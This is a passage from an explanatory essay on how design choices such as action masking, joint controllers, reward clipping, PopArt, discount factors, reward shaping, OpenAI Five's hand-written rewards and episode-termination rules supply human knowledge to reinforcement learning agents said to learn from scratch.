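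Designers simplify the controls in several ways. They can remove actions, such as walking backwards. They can merge buttons, so that the agent makes one choice from a list of combinations instead of a separate choice for each button. They can also discretise a continuous control, for example by replacing free mouse movement with "turn left", "turn right" and "don't turn". Kanervisto and colleagues tested these changes in a toy navigation task, six Atari games, three Doom scenarios, Obstacle Tower and four small tasks within the strategy game StarCraft II.

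On Atari, the reduced lists made no clear difference overall. In the racing game Enduro, agents did better with all 18 actions than with the reduced list. Keen Technologies found that the choice between 18 actions and four had a "surprisingly small impact", because the agent soon settled on a few actions. These results weaken the objection that DQN owed its success to short lists of actions, though neither comparison covers more than a few games.

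The choice of actions mattered much more in other environments. Continuous mouse control prevented learning in all but the simplest Doom scenario. In Obstacle Tower, every agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly, since random steps forwards and backwards cancel out. But in the harder Doom scenarios, agents with more buttons scored higher. Merging buttons brought no clear benefit, and in the toy task it made the agent cope less well as the number of actions grew.

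StarCraft II has hundreds of basic commands, with up to billions of ways to fill in their details. For each of four small tasks, Kanervisto and colleagues listed only the commands that good play requires. In two tasks, gathering resources and producing soldiers, agents limited to the short list scored higher from the start of training. They were still playing at random and had learned nothing, so this early lead came from the designers' list. In the other two tasks, collecting objects and fighting a small battle, the short list did not help.

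### Ruling out illegal moves

An action may be possible at one moment and impossible at the next, so a fixed list of actions is not always enough. With *action masking*, a program determines which actions are currently legal and prevents the agent from choosing the others. AlphaZero used action masking in chess, and OpenAI Five used it in Dota 2.

The policy network gives each action a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each score 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is illegal, the program replaces its score with a large negative number. Its probability drops to practically zero, and the other three rise to 0.33 each. The agent doesn't have to learn that the action is illegal, and training doesn't adjust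 the network's score for it.

To see how much masking helps, Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a square and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares contain a unit that can take orders, so a random choice has a 1 in 8 chance of finding one on a 4-by-4 map, but only a 1 in 288 chance on a 24-by-24 map. They compared masking with a common alternative, which lets the agent make illegal choices and subtracts a penalty from its reward.

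| Map | Average return with masking | Best average return with penalties | Return when the mask is removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, agents without a mask learned almost nothing, whatever the size of the penalty for illegal orders. The largest penalty was often the worst, probably because it discouraged the agent from trying anything. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map, even though the mask covered only the choice of units and they could still give other illegal orders.

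The last column shows how much the trained agents still depended on the mask. When it was removed, agents trained on the largest map kept less than half of their return, and they chose a square with no valid unit about 150 times out of 200 in an episode. The return they kept came from behaviour they had learned and could use without the mask.

Whether a mask counts against a claim of learning from scratch depends on the claim's wording. The claim for AlphaZero makes an exception for the rules of the game, which determine the legal moves, so a mask is consistent with it. A claim that an agent discovered the rules by trial and error would be false if the agent had a mask, even though the mask doesn't indicate which legal moves are good.

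### Controllers beneath the policy

For robots and simulated bodies, an action is a set of numbers, one or more for each joint. The most direct choice is *torque*, the turning force that the motor applies. Many designers instead let the policy choose a target angle for each joint and write a controller that moves the joint there. The usual controller computes the torque $\tau$ as

$$\tau = k_p(\hat{q} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

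Here $\hat{q}$ is the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's turning speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it down. People usually set the two constants, $k_p$ and $k_d$, by hand. Suppose they are 100 and 10, and a knee is 0.2 radians short of its target and turning towards it at 1 radian per second. The torque is 100 × 0.2 − 10 × 1 = 10. If the knee reaches the target at the same speed, the torque becomes −10 and the motor brakes. The controller makes these corrections between the policy's decisions, whereas a policy that outputs torques must learn when to push and when to brake.

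*Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016) compared policies that output target angles with policies that output torques, using a two-legged figure, a dog and a raptor, all simulated in two dimensions. The policies made 60 decisions a second and earned reward for imitating a reference motion. The choice hardly affected the two-legged figure's run, which scored 0.91 out of 1 with target angles and 0.90 with torques. But the bounding dog scored 0.98 with target angles and 0.80 with torques, and the running raptor scored 0.95 and 0.61. Performance also fell more with torques when the policies made fewer decisions per second.

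Peng and van de Panne describe torques as the choice that needs the least domain knowledge. The dog's controller had 40 constants set by hand, and even before training it made each joint resist being pushed off course. They also defend such controllers by pointing out that animals' springy muscles and tendons produce corrective forces without any computation by the brain, so a body driven by bare torques lacks something that animals are born with. On this view, the controller is part of the body. The claim that such an agent learned to walk from scratch can then be true of its gait, but not of the control of each joint.

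Peng and van de Panne used one learning algorithm in their experiments and warn that its settings could affect the comparison. But *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) also lists the type of action, the number of decisions per second and the limits on torque among the design choices that strongly affect whether simulated bodies learn to move. Some designers also write the movements themselves. For one of the learning algorithms tested on the walking robot in *The Open Ant* (2026), the agent only had to choose among eight short movements that the designers had written.

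### Simulators that wait

In most simulators, time advances only when the agent acts, so the agent can compute for as long as it needs. An Atari agent with a slow network will never miss the ball as a result of slow computation. This is mostly fair in chess, where the position doesn't change while a player thinks, although the clock keeps running. In video games and simulated robotics, the pause is a form of help that human players and physical machines don't have.

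An environment that waits for each action helps large networks considerably. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, point out that an environment that doesn't wait needs a default behaviour for when no action is ready, such as standing still or repeating the last action. If a game advances 60 times a second and the network needs a sixth of a second per decision, the default behaviour fills nine frames out of ten. Riemer and colleagues reduce the time spent on default behaviour by running several copies of the network with staggered starting times, so that one finishes on every frame. Each action still responds to an old frame, which does more harm the less predictable the game is.

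The problem is worse for programs that search ahead, as AlphaZero does, because longer searches give better moves. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that keep running while the agent searches. They added a small network that decides how many frames each search lasts, and a fast policy that plays in the meantime. This combination did better than searching for any fixed number of frames. The games still ran at only about nine frames a second on a powerful graphics processor.

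Language model agents usually receive the same help. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that in conventional training the environment stands still while the model writes out its reasoning. This is realistic for most programming tasks, where nothing changes until the agent acts.

To test how Atari agents perform without the pause, Keen Technologies connected a commercial Atari console to a camera and to motors that move the joystick. It found that most older algorithms handled delayed actions fairly well, though their play in Breakout got worse quickly. Many newer algorithms, which learn from much less play, failed because they predict the future as if each action took effect at once. Programming the delay into those predictions could restore much of the performance, but people would then be supplying another fact about the environment.

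The later Physical Atari system runs the games on a small computer instead of a console. Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. That delay is similar to human reaction time and lasts about ten frames of the game. The agent learned its six games with all 18 actions, so learning them requires neither a short list of actions nor a simulator that pauses while the agent chooses. The agent still had some help, since it made a new decision 15 times a second, as with the usual frame skip, and people had set the motor positions for every joystick movement by hand.

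The learned timing was specific to the robot. When Javed and colleagues moved the trained policies to a second robot of the same design, performance fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

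## What earns reward

An agent that can see the game and move the joystick still needs a goal. Atari games provide a score that can serve as one, but DQN's engineers modified that score before the agent learned from it.

### Clipping the Atari score

During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. In 2015 they instead limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when a game awards only whole points. Researchers call this *reward clipping*. They still judged the trained agent by its ordinary game score.

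They clipped the rewards so they could use one learning rate for all the games. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. The games award points on very different scales. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives top scores from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. An agent that expects returns in the thousands also makes errors in the thousands. Larger errors cause larger updates, so a learning rate small enough for such a game is far too small for Pong.

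Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that some of a network's updates grow faster than the rewards do. In the layers below the last one, an update's size depends on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the returns. Doubling all the rewards therefore quadruples these updates. Across 57 games, the typical strength of the learning signal varied by a factor of more than a million without reward clipping and almost 10,000 with it.

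Clipping also changes the goal. Suppose an agent can earn either one reward of 200 points or three rewards of 10 points in the same time. The first option is better by 200 to 30, but clipping each reward to 1 makes the second better by 3 to 1. A perfect player would therefore choose differently with clipping, which makes clipping solution guidance that alters the task.

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but clipping reduces that reward to 1, the same as for eating a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, whereas one trained with the real rewards learned to chase ghosts. Castro adds that clipping hides information about the state of the game, because a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 may come from very different situations. Clipping has no effect in Pong, where every reward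 is already 1 or −1.

An agent with clipped rewards mostly maximises how often it scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues call clipping domain knowledge, since it suits Atari but not tasks in general. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) likewise attributes clipping's good results to the way many Atari games were designed. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe an earlier method that divided every reward by the first non-zero reward the agent received. If that was 10, a 10-point reward becomes 1 and a 200-point reward becomes 20, so the larger reward still counts for more. The method works well only if the first reward is typical of the game.

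Mnih and colleagues disclosed the clipping and warned that it could hurt performance. They applied the same rule to every game, so the clipping doesn't contradict their claim that the agent had no game-specific information. But the common summary, that DQN learned from pixels and the score, omits the fact that clipping changed the objective.

### Rescaling what the network learns

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed instead, leaves the rewards as they are. It rescales the targets, the numbers towards which training moves the network's estimates. The program keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets. The network learns to predict a normalised target, and the program converts the network's output $n$ back into points:

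$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \sigma n + \mu$$

But $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change as the agent improves. Suppose they are 20 and 10, and the network's output for some situation is 1.5, which represents 20 + 10 × 1.5 = 35 points. The agent then discovers larger rewards, and the mean and standard deviation rise to 100 and 50. The same output would now represent 175 points, although the situation has not changed. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer's weights at the same time, so that the output becomes −1.3 and the estimate remains 100 − 50 × 1.3 = 35.

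With PopArt, the strength of the learning signal varied between games by a factor of less than 100. Overall performance was about the same as with clipping, though results on individual games changed a lot. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to a single agent that learned all 57 games. Without clipping, this agent's median score was 101% of a human's, while the same kind of agent without PopArt stayed close to 0%.

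PopArt does not remove every dependence on reward scale. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), when rewards in the small game Catch were multiplied by 1,000, an agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. When rewards were divided by 1,000, the agent did about as badly as random play with or without PopArt. People also have to choose how quickly PopArt updates its running statistics. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), many later Atari agents, including Agent57, use a different method that compresses large targets more than small ones.

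Restoring the real rewards did not always raise the score. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount factor, which made both agents give little weight to distant rewards.

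### How far ahead the agent looks

Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99. The weights that it gives to all future steps add up to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 100$$

so researchers say that the agent has a horizon of about 100 decisions. With a frame skip of 4, that is 400 frames, or about 7 seconds of play. The horizon is not a sharp limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues speak more loosely of "a dozen or so seconds", and a reward 12 seconds away still counts for 16% of its value.

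A horizon this short can change which option is better. Suppose an agent can have one point now or three points in ten seconds, 150 decisions later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three points are worth 3 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.66 now, so the agent should take the single point. With 0.999, they are worth 2.58, so it should wait.

In some tasks, the discount factor is part of the problem, as when inflation makes later money worth less. Atari games have no such reason for discounting, and researchers compare agents by total points. Yet Machado and colleagues report that agents generally score higher when they maximise the discounted sum. The discount factor is therefore guidance here, because it gives the agent a slightly wrong goal that is easier to learn.

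In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to maximise the undiscounted return. It did very poorly across 57 Atari games, although in Bowling it beat some of the best agents of the time. They also let an agent adjust its own discount factor during training, using the undiscounted return to judge whether a change was an improvement. This agent did slightly better than one with a hand-tuned value. The horizons it learned varied widely between games, rising to nearly 1,000 steps or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham and becoming shorter in Surround and Double Dunk. The usual discount factor of 0.99 is therefore a compromise that suits some games better than others.

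### Bonuses for progress

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards for intermediate progress. The designer of a simulated walker might add a small bonus for every step on which the body stays upright. Such bonuses help an agent early in training, just as Breakout's points for each brick do. They are also risky, because the agent maximises the sum of all its rewards without distinguishing the bonuses from the rest.

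Suppose an agent is at point A, two steps from a goal worth 10 points. Point B lies between A and the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99. To help the agent, a designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back. Going straight to the goal now earns 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 10) = 11.9 points. But the agent can also walk from A to B, back to A, to B again and so on, which earns 1 point every second step:

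$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

The best policy is now to go back and forth forever and never reach the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer first gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which says how promising the situation is. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ must then be

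$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. It is also the only kind of change with this guarantee, apart from rescaling all the rewards by a positive factor. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know something about that environment to be sure.

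The reason is that the bonuses along a path cancel. Over three steps, they add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the situations in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final situation has a potential of zero, or if the path goes on forever and discounting shrinks the last term to nothing, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy receives the same total bonus and the ranking of policies stays the same.

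In the example, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, which gives −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the goal. A step from A to B earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the step back earns −0.98.

| Behaviour | Return without a bonus | Return with 1 point per step forward | Return with the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 | 2.0 |

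The potential-based bonus adds exactly 2 points to both behaviours. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based.

A bonus that satisfies the theorem can still contain a great deal of human knowledge. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning algorithms, such a bonus has the same effect on learning as setting the agent's initial estimates according to the potential. The agent begins, in effect, with a person's opinion of which situations are good. For a chess program, the potential could be a count of the pieces. The best way to play would stay the same, but the program would no longer be learning from scratch.

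### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. In a progress report a year earlier, OpenAI (2018) wrote that the system started from random parameters, learned entirely from self-play and used "no human data". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also says that the system trained without human gameplay data, and it lists in detail what people supplied instead.

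The agent earned reward for winning and for many other things that, according to Berner and colleagues, human players generally consider good. The team wrote the list at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. These are some of the items:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
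| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero concerned |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also earns reward through gold and experience, and they thought the total was too high without the penalty. Under these weights, gaining 1,000 units of gold earns more reward than winning the game.

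Further rules adjusted the rewards. The first subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so that the two teams could not both gain by cooperating. The second multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, and without this rule the late game would have dominated the learning. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth 1.3 points (6 × 0.6³), compared with 5 for winning.

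The third rule shared rewards within the team. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

where the designers set $\tau$, which they called "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0$, that hero keeps all 5 points. With $\tau = 0.3$, it receives 3.8 and the others 0.3 each, and with $\tau = 1$ all five receive 1. The designers raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so that each hero first learned to fight and later learned to help the team. They also lengthened the agent's horizon from one minute to 14, although a later training run reached the same level with six.

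Berner and colleagues write that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the theorem's guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero earns reward for gaining gold and keeps that reward when the gold is gone, so the rewards do not cancel as they would with a potential. An accident also showed that the shaped reward could differ from the real goal of winning. While examining a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because it raised the win rate but left the shaped reward almost unchanged.

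To see whether the agent needed the extra rewards, the team trained a smaller version that earned reward only for winning or losing. It reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale on which random play is 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning four games in five. A program that followed hand-written rules scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. The agent learned to play competently without the extra rewards, though much more slowly. The test also lengthened the horizon from three minutes to an hour, and training ended far below champion level. Berner and colleagues describe the extra rewards as important for successful training.

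Hand-written scripts handled other parts of play. They decided which abilities each hero improved, which items it bought and which of them it kept ready for use, and they controlled the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. Berner and colleagues say they kept the scripts mostly for historical reasons. They believe the agent could eventually have done better without them, but saw no need to remove them once it reached superhuman level. Many human players also follow published guides for items and abilities, and Berner and colleagues thank a person who wrote such guides in their acknowledgements.

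The scripts also involve an exception to "no human data". During training, the program randomly varied each hero's shopping list, choosing the new items from those that people usually buy for that hero. According to a footnote, no other part of the system relied on data from human games.

The game was smaller than the one professionals normally play, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. In a test of early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, so the team expected a larger pool to need only a little more training. Nobody tested this at champion level. A separate program chose the heroes before each match, using the agent's predictions of which line-ups would win.

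The team kept changing the design during the ten months of training. Afterwards it trained a second agent from random parameters with the final design. This agent needed about a fifth of the computing power used for the first and won over 98% of its games against it. Berner and colleagues call it the "from-scratch model", which is accurate for its weights, but they point out that the second run would have been impossible without the lessons of the first.

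OpenAI Five learned to move, fight and cooperate through self-play, without imitating human games. But it played a restricted version of Dota 2, and people who knew the game wrote a detailed reward and several scripts for it. The evidence suggests that self-play can produce a competent player without the detailed reward, but it doesn't suggest that self-play would have produced a champion without it.

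### Who writes the reward

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most researchers work on established benchmarks, where the reward comes with the environment. In a practical application, someone has to write the reward, and that choice can decide whether the project succeeds.

People usually find a reward by trial and error: they write one, train an agent, watch what it does and revise. OpenAI's team added the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map after noticing that its five heroes tended to stay together and neglect the rest of it. A later test showed that the penalty helped little. For an earlier agent that played one against one, the team wrote a bonus for "creep blocking", which means slowing down one's own minor troops. Another agent later learned to do this without the bonus, after a team member left it training during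 his holiday. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. OpenAI reports that the version that defeated amateur teams had a bug that gave a large penalty for reaching level 25.

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this way of working in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computer experiments confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it suits another algorithm less well. They saw signs of the same problem when they watched experts design rewards. The experts also tended to judge how good each step was on its own, although the agent maximises the sum over a whole episode. Some of their rewards therefore specified the wrong task, as the bonus for stepping forward does in the example above. In a separate survey, Knox and colleagues found flaws in almost all the published rewards for self-driving cars that they examined.

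A published reward is often the result of many attempts. A reader sees a short formula and an agent that learned from it, but not the earlier formulas that failed. What people learned from those failures is part of the design, so it matters for claims that the agent learned from scratch.

Language models can now do some of this work. In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues presented Eureka, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards as code. Eureka trains an agent with each candidate reward, measures the agent's performance on the task and returns the results to GPT-4, which writes improved versions. In 29 simulated environments, mostly for robots, the resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks.

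Eureka automates the trial and error of designing rewards, but people still supply much of the knowledge. GPT-4 learned from human text and code, which probably included descriptions of many similar tasks. It also received a description of the task and the source code of the environment. People wrote the measure of success used to select among the candidate rewards. An agent trained this way therefore still depends on human knowledge, even if it never saw a human demonstration and no person wrote its reward.

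Other methods infer the reward from expert demonstrations or from people's choices between examples of behaviour, so they use human data in place of human design. In mathematics and programming, a verifier that checks the final answer can replace a detailed reward, but people must still choose the problems and decide what counts as correct.

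## Where episodes start and stop

A simulated body can learn to keep its balance even if no reward mentions balance. What makes this possible is the *termination rule*, the condition under which the environment ends an episode. Suppose the agent earns the same reward $c$ at every step, whatever it does, and the episode ends when the body falls. An episode of $n$ steps then has a return of

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

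With a constant reward of $c$ per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that falls after 20 steps, ending the episode, gets a return of about 18$c$, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps gets about 100$c$. The best policy is to stay up if $c$ is +1 and to fall at once if $c$ is −1. If falling did not end the episode, both agents would get the same return and would have nothing to learn.

Ng and colleagues' theorem about harmless bonuses explains why a constant reward can have this effect. A constant bonus fits their formula if every situation has a potential of −100$c$, because 0.99 × (−100$c$) + 100$c$ = $c$. In a task that never ends, the bonus therefore changes nothing. But if the task ends when the body falls, the potential after the fall has to be zero. The step on which the body falls would then have to give a reward of 100$c$ to make up for the bonuses the agent will miss, and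 ordinary environments give no reward after a fall.

### Walkers that must not fall

Hopper is a standard test task in which the agent controls a simulated one-legged body. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that an episode ends when the body's height falls below 0.7 metres. The agent earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every time step it stays alive. In one of the paper's experiments, which used no discounting, an agent that had failed to learn to hop stood still and collected the bonus.

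The size of the bonus matters as well as its sign. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per step alive and subtracts a penalty for effort. If an untrained agent flails enough to lose 1.5 points per step to the penalty, each step earns −0.5, and the agent can improve its return by falling sooner. The designer has to set the bonus and the penalty so that even a clumsy beginner earns more by staying up than by falling.

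The rule is part of the task specification if people define the task as walking upright, but it is guidance if they define the task as moving forward by any means, because it then excludes crawling and rolling, which an optimal policy might otherwise use.

*DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, and it normally ends an episode when the character touches the ground in the wrong way. When the researchers let every episode run for its full 20 seconds instead, some characters fell over and mimed the movement while lying on the ground. This earned them part of the imitation reward without having to get up. The researchers switched the rule off when they tested the trained policies, so the characters trained with it had learned to stay up without it. Most of the results come from a single training run per policy, though the researchers saw consistent behaviour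 when they repeated runs.

Reda and colleagues also count termination rules and starting states among the influential design choices. A description that lists only the rewards can therefore omit much of the design that helped a walker learn to walk.

### A survival bonus hidden in imitation learning

The sign of the reward can have the same effect even when nobody intended a survival bonus. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which studied *adversarial imitation learning*, a family of methods that learn the reward from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output $D$, between 0 and 1, is higher for steps that resemble the expert's, and the agent's reward increases with $D$.

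Researchers had used several formulas to turn $D$ into a reward, including $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$. Both rise with $D$, but the first is never negative, which encourages the agent to prolong an episode, while the second is never positive, which encourages the agent to end it.

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Hopper with an untrained discriminator. It output 0.5 for every step, so the first formula gave a constant reward of about 0.69, which contained no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Part of the score came from the bonus for staying alive in Hopper's own reward. But a reader who saw only the result might have thought the agent had learned from the demonstrations what it had actually learned from the termination rule.

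The same formula does harm when the agent ought to finish quickly. In an example from the paper, the expert goes from place 1 to place 2 and on to a goal, where the episode ends. The discriminator's rewards are 0.301 for the step from 1 to 2, 0.477 for the step to the goal and about 0 for a step back, which the expert never takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns

$$0.301 + 0.99 \times 0.477 = 0.77$$

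An agent that steps back once before going to the goal gets

$$0.301 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.301 + 0.99^3 \times 0.477 = 1.06$$

The detour yields more reward than a perfect imitation. When a simulated robot arm had to reach or push blocks, agents using this formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and agents tend to end episodes early.

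Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for what comes after the ending. In theory, a finished episode continues forever in an *absorbing state*, where nothing happens and every reward is zero. They mark this state with an extra input and use the discriminator to score it like any other. Ending an episode then becomes attractive if the expert's episodes end at a goal and unattractive if the expert keeps going. With the untrained discriminator, the absorbing state would also give a reward of 0.69 per step, so falling and staying up would both have a return of 69 and the hidden bonus would disappear. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the same kind of human demonstrations.

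### When losing a life ends the episode

In many Atari games, the player has several lives and the game ends when the last one is gone. Machado and colleagues report that DQN's designers ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life in the 2015 DQN study. They still tested the trained agent on whole games.

The rule changes the training target, which is normally the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. At an ending, the target is the reward alone. Suppose the agent drops the ball in Breakout with lives left and can expect a return of 20 from the next life. Without the rule, the target for its last action is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which barely reflects the mistake. The rule reduces that target to 0.

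When the player loses a life, the code labels that step as the end of an episode, but the game does not restart. Play continues with the next life and whatever bricks remain. According to *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, in the documentation of the current software library Stable-Baselines3, "the learner need not know about any of this behind-the-scenes".

In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) rebuilt DQN and called the rule essential to its published performance. In Breakout, their agent improved much faster with the rule. The agent without it caught up by about halfway through training, though its scores varied more. In Seaquest, the agent with the rule was better throughout.

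*Observe and Look Further* (2018) explains that the rule makes an agent averse to risk, because an action that ends the episode has no future value. This effect depends on the sign of the rewards, as it does for walkers. Almost all Atari games award positive points, so an agent that ends the episode gives up points it could have earned. In a game where the agent expected to lose points, the same rule would encourage it to lose lives deliberately.

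Ending an episode whenever the agent loses a life can also hurt. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for exploring and some randomness in the controls. After 200 million frames, it averaged 1,127 points without the rule and 143 with it. They call the evidence anecdotal. Their explanation is that losing a life is very different from starting a new episode. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) adds that an agent trained with the rule can't learn the true consequences of losing a life. In *Dopamine*'s comparisons, the rule improved scores in some of the simpler games, and it made less difference to DQN than to later agents.

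Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They doubt that ending them whenever the agent loses a life helps, and they want agents to use as little game-specific information as possible. Roderick and colleagues defend ending episodes at a lost life, partly because many people know from their first game that losing a life is bad. They also concede that this gives the agent strong extra information that a robot in the real world would not have.

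The defence is reasonable, but it implies that the rule substitutes for something a human player already knows. The 2015 agent is also described as receiving only the pixels and the score, but to apply the rule, the code used the number of lives, which the emulator tracks for each game. Roderick and colleagues had to modify the emulator's interface to get this number. The practice has continued despite the recommendation against it. Castro and colleagues' software leaves the rule off by default, while Stable-Baselines3 leaves it on.

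*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives a rough idea of how much such help is worth. The researchers retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, without the lives signal, with all 18 actions and with sticky actions. Its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. That drop is almost as large as Rainbow's lead over DQN when both train under the same conditions. The researchers made all three changes at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from removing the lives signal.

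### Code that presses the start button

Some Atari games don't start until the player presses a button. In Breakout, the player has to press Fire to make the ball appear, both at the start and after every lost life. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent can easily get stuck there, filling its store of past steps with pictures of a game in which nothing happens. They expect the problem to be worse with all 18 actions, because the agent has more useless ones to try.

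Some games don't start until the player presses Fire. Stable-Baselines3 handles this with a *wrapper*, a layer of code between the agent and the game. At the start of each episode, the wrapper presses Fire and then takes the next action on the game's list. If losing a life also ends the episode, the wrapper does this after every lost life too. The library adds the wrapper to every game whose action list includes Fire, whether or not the game needs Fire to start.

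A perfect player would press the button anyway, so the wrapper guides the agent without changing the task. It supplies very little knowledge, but without that knowledge an agent may have nothing to learn from. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that a general agent should learn to press the button itself. This is clearly possible, since releasing the ball was one of the agent's actions in Roderick and colleagues' version of DQN. The wrapper matters mainly for claims that an agent learned the controls without help.

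### Mistaking a timeout for an ending

Many environments also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such a limit. It can be part of the task, as in a race to get as far as possible in ten seconds, or it can be used only to help training, because frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. The two cases need different treatment, and they found that researchers and the designers of popular benchmarks had largely overlooked this.

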